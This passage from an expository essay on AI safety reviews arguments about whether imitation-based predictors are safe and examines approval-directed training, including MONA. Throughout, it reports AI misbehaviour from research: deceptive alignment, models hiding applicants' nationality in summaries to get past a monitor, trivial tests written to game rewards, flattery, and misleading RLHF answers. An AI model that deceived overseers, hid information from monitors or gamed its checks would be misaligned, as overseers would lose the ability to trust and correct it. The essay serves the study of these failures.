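The oldest of the six, *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008), responds to people who proposed a superintelligent machine that would only answer questions and so would need no goals. Yudkowsky argued that it would need goals "in order to decide how to think", because it would have to choose which information to gather and which methods to try, and find the right answer among a vast number of wrong ones. He compared this to a person who is asked the time and says "7:30". She doesn't feel that she is pursuing a goal, but her answer depends on a watch she bought and skills she learned as a child.

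Yudkowsky thought that building a safe oracle would raise the same problems as building a safe agent, because a machine with the goal of answering questions might pursue it in ways nobody wanted. For example, it might fill the universe with tiny users who ask easy questions.

Cohen and Hutter accept that a good predictor may need a part that directs its attention, and that this part may have accuracy as its goal. But they deny that controlling people would seem useful to it. Suppose a program that forecasts Dora's ticket sales has time to consult either last year's sales or the weather. The part that chooses between them needs to estimate how each choice will affect the forecast. The simplest model that does this covers only the calculation. A richer model would also include the physical computer running the calculation, which might affect the outside world if it malfunctioned. But none of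 the program's earlier choices has had such an effect, so nothing in its experience favors the richer model.

Cohen and Hutter distinguish knowing how the world works from knowing what would change if the program chose differently. An excellent predictor might know about computers because it knows about the Earth, but only the second kind of knowledge would help it plan, and that has to be added to the first.

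This rebuttal succeeds for a system that learns from fixed data, because its choices have no outside effects to learn from. It fails once developers train the system to send emails or run code, because the training data then includes the effects of its actions. Developers now train many language models this way, so the rebuttal applies only to the initial predictor, not to the model they eventually sell.

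### Solomonoff's predictor

Christiano's argument, from 2016, concerns Solomonoff's ideal method for predicting the next symbol in a sequence. Arbital describes the method as starting from a mixture of all computable probability distributions and updating it on the evidence. The method considers every program that prints a sequence of symbols and, like the ideal imitator in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, gives shorter programs more weight. If L(*p*) is the length of program *p* in bits, the probability of seeing a sequence *x* is

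P(*x*) = Σ 2^(−L(*p*)), summed over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*.

Suppose the sequence so far is 0101 and only two programs fit it. Their lengths here are invented.

| Program | Length | Weight | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 over and over | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 |
| Print 0101, then 1 forever | 14 bits | 1/16,384 | 1 |

The first program has 16 times the weight of the second, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. If the next symbol is 0, the second program no longer fits the data and the predictor discards it.

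*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) credits Solomonoff with completing the Bayesian theory of learning, because his method settles which hypotheses to consider and how plausible each one is at the start. The method has two well-known defects: the starting plausibilities depend on the programming language used to express the hypotheses, and no computer can calculate the predictions exactly. Defenders usually answer that different languages lead to the same forecasts given enough data, and that computable approximations exist. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these two answers are in tension.

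### Minds inside the hypotheses

Christiano's argument starts from the fact that the method ignores how long a program takes to run. A short program may therefore simulate an entire universe, and intelligent beings may evolve in it. The argument continues as follows:

1. The beings discover that their universe has simple laws, and infer that somebody elsewhere may be using Solomonoff's method to make important decisions.
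2. They arrange for some part of their universe to print a sequence that matches what that person has observed so far.
3. Their program fits the evidence, so it keeps its weight.
4. At an important moment they print something false, chosen to steer the decision in their favour.

Mark Xu explained in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* how such a roundabout program could be the shortest. He imagined a version of Python in which programmers must type every letter of a command ten times, except for text inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to type one command that runs quoted text as ordinary Python, which loses any safety features of the modified language. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts what a person will type next might work by simulating another universe with its own inhabitants.

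Xu guessed that a simple universe containing intelligent life would take between 10 and 1,000 bytes to describe. He estimated that the evidence surrounding an important decision comes to at least a million bytes, so the description of the universe is tiny by comparison. He also guessed that the beings would care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, and about one decision in a thousand. By betting only on those, they could multiply their weight by between a billion and a trillion, equivalent to 30 to 40 bits of program length.

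The reward-seeking twins that an ideal imitator can contain are penalized for their extra instructions. Xu argued that the beings avoid this penalty because they think of the betrayal themselves, so it doesn't have to be written into the program.

Cohen and Hutter deny that this hypothesis would be among the simplest that fit the evidence. The beings have to choose at random which important universe to imitate, and would need luck to choose the right one. A program that picks directly from the same list of important universes needs no beings, so it should be shorter. Specifying where on Earth the observations come from adds the same length to either program. They add that if the version with the beings were simpler, people ought to believe it about their own lives.

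The rebuttal depends on whether "important universe" has a short definition of its own. If the shortest definition is "whatever such beings would want to influence", it refers to the beings again and the rebuttal fails. Christiano and Cohen had debated a related question in the comments on Cohen's *Response to “What does the universal prior actually look like?”* (2021). Cohen argued that the beings couldn't know which of their machine's operations print the output. With 80 instructions that might each print a 0, print a 1 or do nothing, there are 3⁸⁰ possibilities, so picking the right one by chance takes about 127 bits. Christiano answered that the beings could send their message through many possible channels at once and ignore those that nobody could control. He thought that a camera on Earth, which nobody had built to be easy to read, would take far longer to describe. Neither side can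 measure these lengths, so the dispute about the ideal predictor remains open.

The argument has much less force against real systems. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* points out that nobody, including the beings, can run Solomonoff's method. They would have to influence a practical substitute, which would favour programs that run quickly, and simulating a whole universe to predict one person's typing would be extremely slow. One reply was that a reasoner doesn't need to simulate a system to influence it, just as an expert doesn't need to simulate a government to sway it, and that real learning methods are inefficient enough for a better reasoner to arise inside them. This version of the argument involves an inner optimizer but no distant civilizations.

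A designer who still worries about the ideal case can use the pessimistic imitator, in which a hypothesis controlled by hostile beings can make an action less likely but never more likely. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the human in charge, there is a limit on how likely it becomes under an imitator that starts out knowing nothing.

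### Planning like a person

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the machine learning researcher David Krueger made a more practical argument. He reasoned that a system that learns to plan by copying people will not copy their planning exactly, and that the difference might be dangerous. His example was a system that copies a person who plans only so far ahead, but leaves out the limit. Dora, for instance, plans one season at a time and wouldn't upset her staff to save money. "Get as much money as possible for the theatre" is a shorter rule than the one she follows, so a system that prefers simple explanations might adopt it.

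Krueger was unsure how much this mattered. He conceded that mistakes in imitation might be fairly harmless, and that designers could restrict the system to solutions that don't involve planning.

Cohen and Hutter deny that anything in the data would be best explained by unlimited planning. An unlimited planner would take extraordinary measures to make sure it reached its goal, and nobody does. Even people who spend decades making smaller computer chips do not first seize the world's resources to be certain of success. Even if a few decisions happen to match what an unlimited planner would do, a system that planned without limit in those cases and copied people everywhere else would need a longer description than one that copied people throughout.

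Cohen and Krueger had already argued about this in 2019. Krueger called the point very good, but he was thinking of a neural network, which may learn a general idea before its details. It might learn "this is planning" before it learned "this is planning the way a person does", and be dangerous in between. In ordinary pretraining nobody carries out the actions the network predicts, so an unsafe stage matters only if it lasts until release. The rebuttal therefore holds for an accurate imitator that has finished training, but it doesn't cover one whose developers stopped early, or situations too rare in the data for the network to have learned the details.

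Yudkowsky also argued in January 2023 that a system able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree, but they deny that the system would use this ability. Part of an imitator might work out which emails would get a computer built, but the imitator would send them only if it predicted that the person would. This is a good answer to the argument as stated, but the system still has the ability, and developers who later reward it for results can train it to plan for them.

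### Behaving well only in training

Evan Hubinger and four co-authors gave inner optimizers their fullest treatment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They described a possibility called deceptive alignment. Applied to an imitator, it goes like this:

1. Training happens to produce a network that contains a planner with a goal of its own.
2. The planner works out that it is in training, and that a wrong prediction will cause the training to alter it.
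3. It therefore has the network predict people accurately, and its goal survives.
4. After release, it acts on its goal.

The 2019 paper claimed only that this might happen, and Cohen and Hutter point out that its examples concern reinforcement learning. They then argue against the second and third steps.

Cohen and Hutter argue against the second step by saying that nothing in the task would teach the planner that it lives in a lasting world. Each prediction is a separate calculation, and a planner that treated the calculation as its entire world would predict just as well. This rebuttal is weaker for language models than for other imitators, because their training text includes a great deal about how developers train and release language models, and they can learn those facts from it. They would still have to apply the facts to themselves, and Cohen and Hutter would say that training on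 prediction gives them no reason to, though it also doesn't penalize a planner that does.

Cohen and Hutter's objection to the third step is better. During training, the planner's only useful act is to approve whatever the imitating part of the network produces, which they remark a rock could do. Training adjusts the network's numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. The planner's parameters add nothing to accuracy, so training should gradually turn them to other uses. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network trained both to identify what is in a picture and to name the artist of a song. If developers stop training it on songs, it will lose that skill as the same parameters adapt to pictures.

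Cohen and Hutter don't claim that this argument is conclusive. They say it becomes more complicated if the network uses the same parameters in several places, as language models do at every position in a text. They also don't say how quickly training would remove the planner, so it might still be there when training ends. And the argument depends on the planner being useless, but a planner becomes useful when developers move on from prediction and reward a model for passing tests or finishing long tasks.

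### What no human has done

Cohen and Hutter answer the six arguments and add a simple one. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A system that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator to imitate well.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Matthew agreed with the conclusion of Cohen and Hutter's paper but thought the first half of its argument was weak. He argued that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, which doesn't show what a person would do with the power. Another commenter replied that very few people would want to acquire $10 trillion without the broad consent of others. Matthew said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would want to.

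He is more convincing here, because the history of people who lacked a power is poor evidence of how they would use it. The second half of the argument still holds, since Matthew was also fairly confident that most people wouldn't choose extinction. But Matthew thought imitators were safe mainly because they wouldn't be very powerful, which he considered a poor long-term safeguard. Christiano's iterated amplification was meant to make a system built from imitations much more powerful than any person.

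### A faithful forecast of something dangerous

A predictor with no goals can still produce harmful text if it predicts a harmful writer. In a 2022 short story by Gwern, an AI comes to treat its recent actions as the opening of a story about a superintelligent machine, and continues that story. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitator of that author would describe the takeover in general terms, as a novelist does, and the plan wouldn't work if someone carried it out.

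The answer works as long as the imitated writers are human. Hubinger and four colleagues considered what happens when they aren't in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They looked for safe ways to use a powerful predictor, chiefly by choosing the situation it is asked to predict. Suppose a user gives it the title page of an outstanding scientific paper dated some years in the future and asks for the rest. An accurate predictor has to account for who would have written such a paper, and by then the author might be an AI. If that AI had hostile aims, the predictor would reproduce the AI's paper, including any trap in it.

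Asking for better work makes the predictor more likely to imitate an AI author. Suppose it predicts that AI systems will write 10% of the papers in the period it is predicting, and that an AI's paper will be nine times as likely as a person's to be outstanding. If the user asks for an ordinary paper, the chance that the predicted author is an AI is about 10%. If the user asks for an outstanding one, the chance is (0.1 × 9) / (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1), or 50%.

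The obvious remedy is to describe a situation in which a human almost certainly wrote the text, for example by giving an earlier date or naming a scientist as the author. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle required a similar choice of imagined world. The remedy limits the predictor, like an imitator, to work that people could plausibly have done. It also works only if the predictor treats the description as true. A model trained on a lot of recent text may assign a higher probability to a page dated 2015 being a current user's prompt than to it being a real page from 2015.

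None of the rebuttals to hidden goals applies to this worry, because the predictor is doing exactly what its training rewarded.

### What reading about AI does to a model

Two kinds of experiment provide evidence on whether a language model gets its behavior from the characters in its training data. Some researchers change the text about AI that a model is first trained on. Others train a finished model on one narrow habit and see what else changes.

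In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that differed mainly in how it portrayed AI systems. Some models read extra synthetic documents in which AIs behaved badly, and others read extra documents in which AIs behaved well. The researchers then described situations in which an AI assistant had to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, and counted how often each model chose the harmful one. The documents about badly behaved AIs raised this rate noticeably, and those about well-behaved AIs lowered it from 45% to 9%. Later training as an assistant weakened these differences but didn't remove them.

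This result supports nostalgebraist's suggestion that published fears about AI shape the models trained on them. Hubinger had doubted that the effect was substantial. The good documents had the larger effect, so developers may be able to use the same mechanism to make models safer.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) did the second kind of experiment in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers said that AI should rule over people.

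In their control experiments, the broad change didn't appear when the examples contained the same flawed code but the user had asked for it for a class on computer security. This suggests that the change came from what the code implied about the assistant writing it, rather than from the code itself. A predictor would behave this way if it had concluded that the text came from a malicious character and then continued in that character. Wang and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, found further evidence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Inside the altered models they identified a pattern of activity associated with morally questionable characters, and a few hundred examples of harmless behaviour were enough to restore the model's usual conduct.

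Betley and colleagues trained their model by imitation, teaching it to copy recorded answers. Cohen and Hutter rely on the imitator having to fit all of its data, which includes ordinary behaviour of every kind. But six thousand examples of one habit leave almost everything else undetermined, and Betley and colleagues' model took on a character that nobody had demonstrated. An imitator's safety therefore depends on how much of its later work resembles what people showed it.

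These experiments give little evidence about inner optimizers. The models could have produced these results by choosing a character from the training data, without planning or having a hidden goal. The models were also weaker than today's, and the tests mostly recorded what they said or chose in written scenarios. A stronger predictor might be better at distinguishing stories about AI from facts about itself, and so be less affected by the stories. It might also infer a writer's character from subtler clues and change its behavior more. A model of the kind that Hubinger and his colleagues described in 2019 would pass all of these tests because it would recognize them as tests.

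## Does approval reward good work or work that looks good?

An approval-directed agent may take actions that its overseer wrongly likes, and a more capable agent will find more of these actions. Training on ratings has a similar effect even on a system with no hidden goal, so Dora's assistant may learn to write reports she enjoys reading instead of correct ones.

### Flaws that only the maker can see

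In 2016 Christiano and MIRI's researchers studied a version of this difficulty that they called the informed oversight problem. Approval-direction assumes that a smart person with time to think can judge a simpler program. Taylor and colleagues used an example of plagiarism to show why this may be false. Suppose someone trains a program to write original novels, and it copies an existing one, rewording each sentence by a simple rule. A reader who compared the two books would notice at once, but the reader doesn't know which of millions of books to compare, and a text search would find nothing. Because the program needed only one book to copy and the judge may have to check them all, being smarter than the program doesn't help the judge much.

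Their more extreme example is again a program that hides messages in pictures of cats, this time for an accomplice. The finest details of an ordinary picture are random. The program encrypts a message with the accomplice's public key, which can lock a message but not unlock it, and hides the result in those details. Without the private key, an encrypted message looks random too, so no judge, however intelligent, can tell the two kinds of picture apart by looking at them.

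Christiano's remedy was to have the system produce a report along with each action. For a novel, the report could list every work that the story copies or refers to. But an honest list would lower the rating of a plagiarized novel, so a system rewarded only for the novel would leave out the source. Taylor and colleagues therefore wanted to train the system on both how good the action looks in light of the report and how informative the report is about the action.

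That only shifts the difficulty, since someone must still judge whether the list is complete. The designers must also choose what the report contains. A list of books would expose plagiarism but not a hidden message, and Taylor and colleagues didn't know what kind of report would expose an offence nobody had thought of.

They also reviewed methods for looking inside a system to see why it made a decision. Some showed which parts of the input had influenced an answer, and others used models simple enough for a person to read in full. None dealt with a capable system that might manipulate its supervisors.

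In Arbital's copy of *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano imagined overseers working with their AI assistants for perhaps a week before judging an action. He called it a big open question whether they would then be well enough informed.

### What training on ratings has done

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested language models for this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used human feedback to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was right, and compared those verdicts with the correct answers.

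After training, the models convinced people more often but were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and by 18.3 for the programs. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests their judges tended to try. Nobody had asked the models to do this, but training had reinforced whatever earned approval, much as it taught OpenAI's simulated robot hand to look as if it were holding an object.

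A slower judge would catch some of these errors, but commercial training relies on quick ratings.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. It reported that the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The model did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery, and it released the update.

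In a preprint from October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, flattering answers made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to resolve a quarrel. Participants still rated those answers as better and trusted the flattering model more, so training on their ratings would reward flattery.

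### Approval without later outcomes

In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method that targets multi-step reward hacking. In this kind of hacking, a system games its reward through at least two actions together, such as weakening a test and then passing it. The paper distinguishes this from single-step reward hacking, in which one bad action, such as a flattering answer, earns a high reward by itself. MONA does not target the single-step kind.

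Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an action according to everything that follows from it. In situation *s*, it favours the action *a* with the highest value of

r(*s*, *a*) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps and γ is the discount factor. MONA drops all the later rewards and favours the action with the highest value of

rᴵ(*s*, *a*) + rᴬ(*s*, *a*).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The optimization is short-sighted, so any foresight has to come from the overseer, who must judge the action without waiting to see what happens. If rᴵ is zero, the method is nearly the same as Christiano's rule of taking the action with the highest expected approval, and Farquhar and colleagues cite his 2014 post as a similar target. TAMER had also ignored later rewards, but to speed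 up learning rather than to prevent cheating.

Suppose Dora's assistant chooses how to measure a publicity campaign and then runs it. Dora rates the choice of measure, and the campaign gets a score on that measure.

| Measure the assistant chooses | Dora's rating of the choice | Score of the campaign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets sold to new customers | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Leaflets handed out | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

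Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no discounting, teaches the assistant to count leaflets, because an easy measure raises the reward at the next step. MONA compares only Dora's ratings for the first step, 0.6 for counting tickets and 0.4 for counting leaflets, so the assistant counts tickets. Dora only has to find leaflets a slightly odd thing to count; she doesn't have to foresee that the assistant might dump them in a bin.

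### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. They gave both methods the same rewards in each, so that only the optimization differed.

| Setting | Task | What ordinary reinforcement learning taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write tests for a problem, then code that passes them | Trivial tests and code that passes only those | Varied tests and better code |
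| Loan decisions | Summarize an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that secretly convey nationality | Neutral summaries |
| Camera Dropbox, a small grid world | Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera, then push in two boxes | Push in one box |

In the programming task, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests, and a second copy of the model graded them for correctness but not for how much they covered. The first copy then wrote code and received a score based on the share of its own tests that the code passed. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

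After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to cheat. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. It got less training reward but did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen.

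The loan data were artificial. The researchers labelled every Welsh applicant "accept" and every English one "reject", so nationality always predicted the right decision, while income and expenses did so 70% of the time. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA came close to 0.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher, which required using nationality, although a monitor that penalized any mention of nationality found almost nothing.

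The model conveyed the applicant's nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh woman with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. Switching nationalities made the decisions of the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning much worse but did not change those of the MONA model.

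The experiment shows that a model can learn to pass hidden information to its own later steps, but it is weaker evidence that monitoring causes it to do so. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty for mentioning nationality, so that it became a reward, and the model still used the hidden signal. They suspect that Gemini's earlier training had already made it reluctant to mention nationality.

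In Camera Dropbox, the more steps ahead the training looked, the more often the agent blocked the camera. When one agent started from a policy that always cheated, MONA trained the cheating out of it. This suggests that MONA changes which behavior training rewards, and doesn't merely keep an agent from discovering how to cheat.

The researchers also built an auction game in which they expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two bidders to collude. The bidders tried various ways of coordinating but never settled on one, so the researchers couldn't use the game to test whether MONA prevents collusion.

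### Where the forecast comes from

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer sets rᴬ. In another loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a separate copy of the model that was no longer being trained, and used the quality of that copy's decision as the approval. The model again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its summaries, writing gloomy or cheerful ones that steered the copy toward decisions that earned approval. This happened even though the copy's decisions seem a sensible measure of a summary's usefulness.

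Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether an action would help her finish the task herself, but this rules out plans she couldn't carry out. They expect she will often do better to estimate how useful the action would be if the agent continued the task, without seeing what it does next. At the other extreme, she plays out the whole task and approves whichever action leads to the highest reward, which makes MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

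A better forecaster can therefore be more dangerous than a worse one. If the overseer used a prediction market to forecast the reward for a loan summary, some traders might spot the hidden nationality and bet on a high reward. She would see only the high price, and would reward the trick without knowing about it.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had made a related objection in 2020. In Filan's account of it, a person judges the opening of a book by imagining the finished work. If she imagines a book that sells well but misses that it is propaganda, her approval of the first paragraph rewards a plan for the whole book. Filan thought the danger was greatest when the overseer knows enough to foresee the good result but not enough to recognize the bad means. An overseer who knows less can't foresee the high reward, so it won't lead her to approve the plan, and one who knows more will understand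 how the plan works and reject it.

Lindner accepted that such a plan could score best under MONA, but thought training was much less likely to find it. Training changes a system in small steps, and each step towards the plan would have to look at least as good to the overseer as ordinary work. He expected the early steps of most schemes to look strange.

This is plausible, but the programming experiment supports it less firmly than the results suggest. Filan asked why MONA didn't also produce trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner answered that the grading model probably rated thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The researchers hadn't tried a grader that rated trivial and thorough tests equally. If Dora rated leaflets and tickets equally, MONA would give the assistant no reason to prefer either, and the assistant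 would keep doing whatever it had tended to do before.

### What MONA gives up

A system that ignores rewards after the current step will usually collect less reward overall. Farquhar and colleagues proved that it can still do better than an imitator. If the approval for an action equals the exact value of letting an expert take over afterward, a system that maximizes immediate reward plus approval does at least as well as the expert in every situation, while a perfect imitator only equals the expert. Real overseers can't supply exact values, so the theorem shows that this is possible but not that it should be expected in practice.

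The researchers' example of what MONA could lose is the 37th move of the second game between AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts at first took for a blunder. They thought such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less pessimistic because Lee thought hard about the move and commentators soon understood some of its point. He proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner thought this was a great experiment but had no plans to run it. He expected that systems trained myopically could surpass their overseers in research, because he often recognizes good proposals that he wouldn't have thought of.

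Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose strategies people will no longer understand. They don't recommend it for current systems, because developers can still notice and correct those systems' cheating.

There is still little follow-up work. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the grid-world result against data that Google DeepMind had released. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath didn't repeat the full training, so this confirms the original analysis but isn't an independent replication.

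The original researchers had calculated perfect approval from an ideal policy. In his own experiments, Heath used learned approval instead. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely each action was to lead to intended behaviour or to cheating, and the reward was the difference between the estimates. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. That version trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of his results come from single runs.

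### Did approval fail gracefully?

Christiano predicted in 2014 that an agent with a careless overseer would become lackadaisical and that people would soon notice. Heath's agent came close to this, since poor approval left it mostly useless rather than harmful. In the original grid world, noisier approval also made a short-sighted agent less reliable at its task. But the prediction didn't hold completely there, because at longer horizons very noisy approval led to more cheating than no approval at all.

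The results from language models are worse for his argument, because the raters' mistakes were not random. People who are short of time tend to accept a confident argument, and people in a quarrel like to hear that they are right. Training reinforces answers that exploit these regular mistakes. An agent may become lazy if its overseer is careless, but it can also become persuasive if a careful overseer has a blind spot. The judges in Wen and colleagues' study were trying to get the answer right, and the models still became better at fooling them.

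People noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but the flattery was crude, and those who noticed it were outside the process that had approved it. No outside critics caught the wrong answers in the 2024 study, which were found only by checking them against the answer key.

MONA would not have prevented either failure, because each happened within a single answer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards, but an agent still gains by making the current action look better than it is. In the programming task, some models wrote code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs, which worked because they knew what to look for.

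MONA adds to Christiano's case a limit on how far a mistaken rating can spread. An agent that gains nothing from later approval has no reason to use today's error to prepare a larger one. The harm an error can do then depends on the size of a step, and Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step too small to do unacceptable damage. If Dora's assistant proposes to "cut yearly overheads by £1,500", one careless rating could lead it to cancel the fire insurance. If it has to ask before it writes to the insurer, she will probably refuse, but she will also have many more requests to read.
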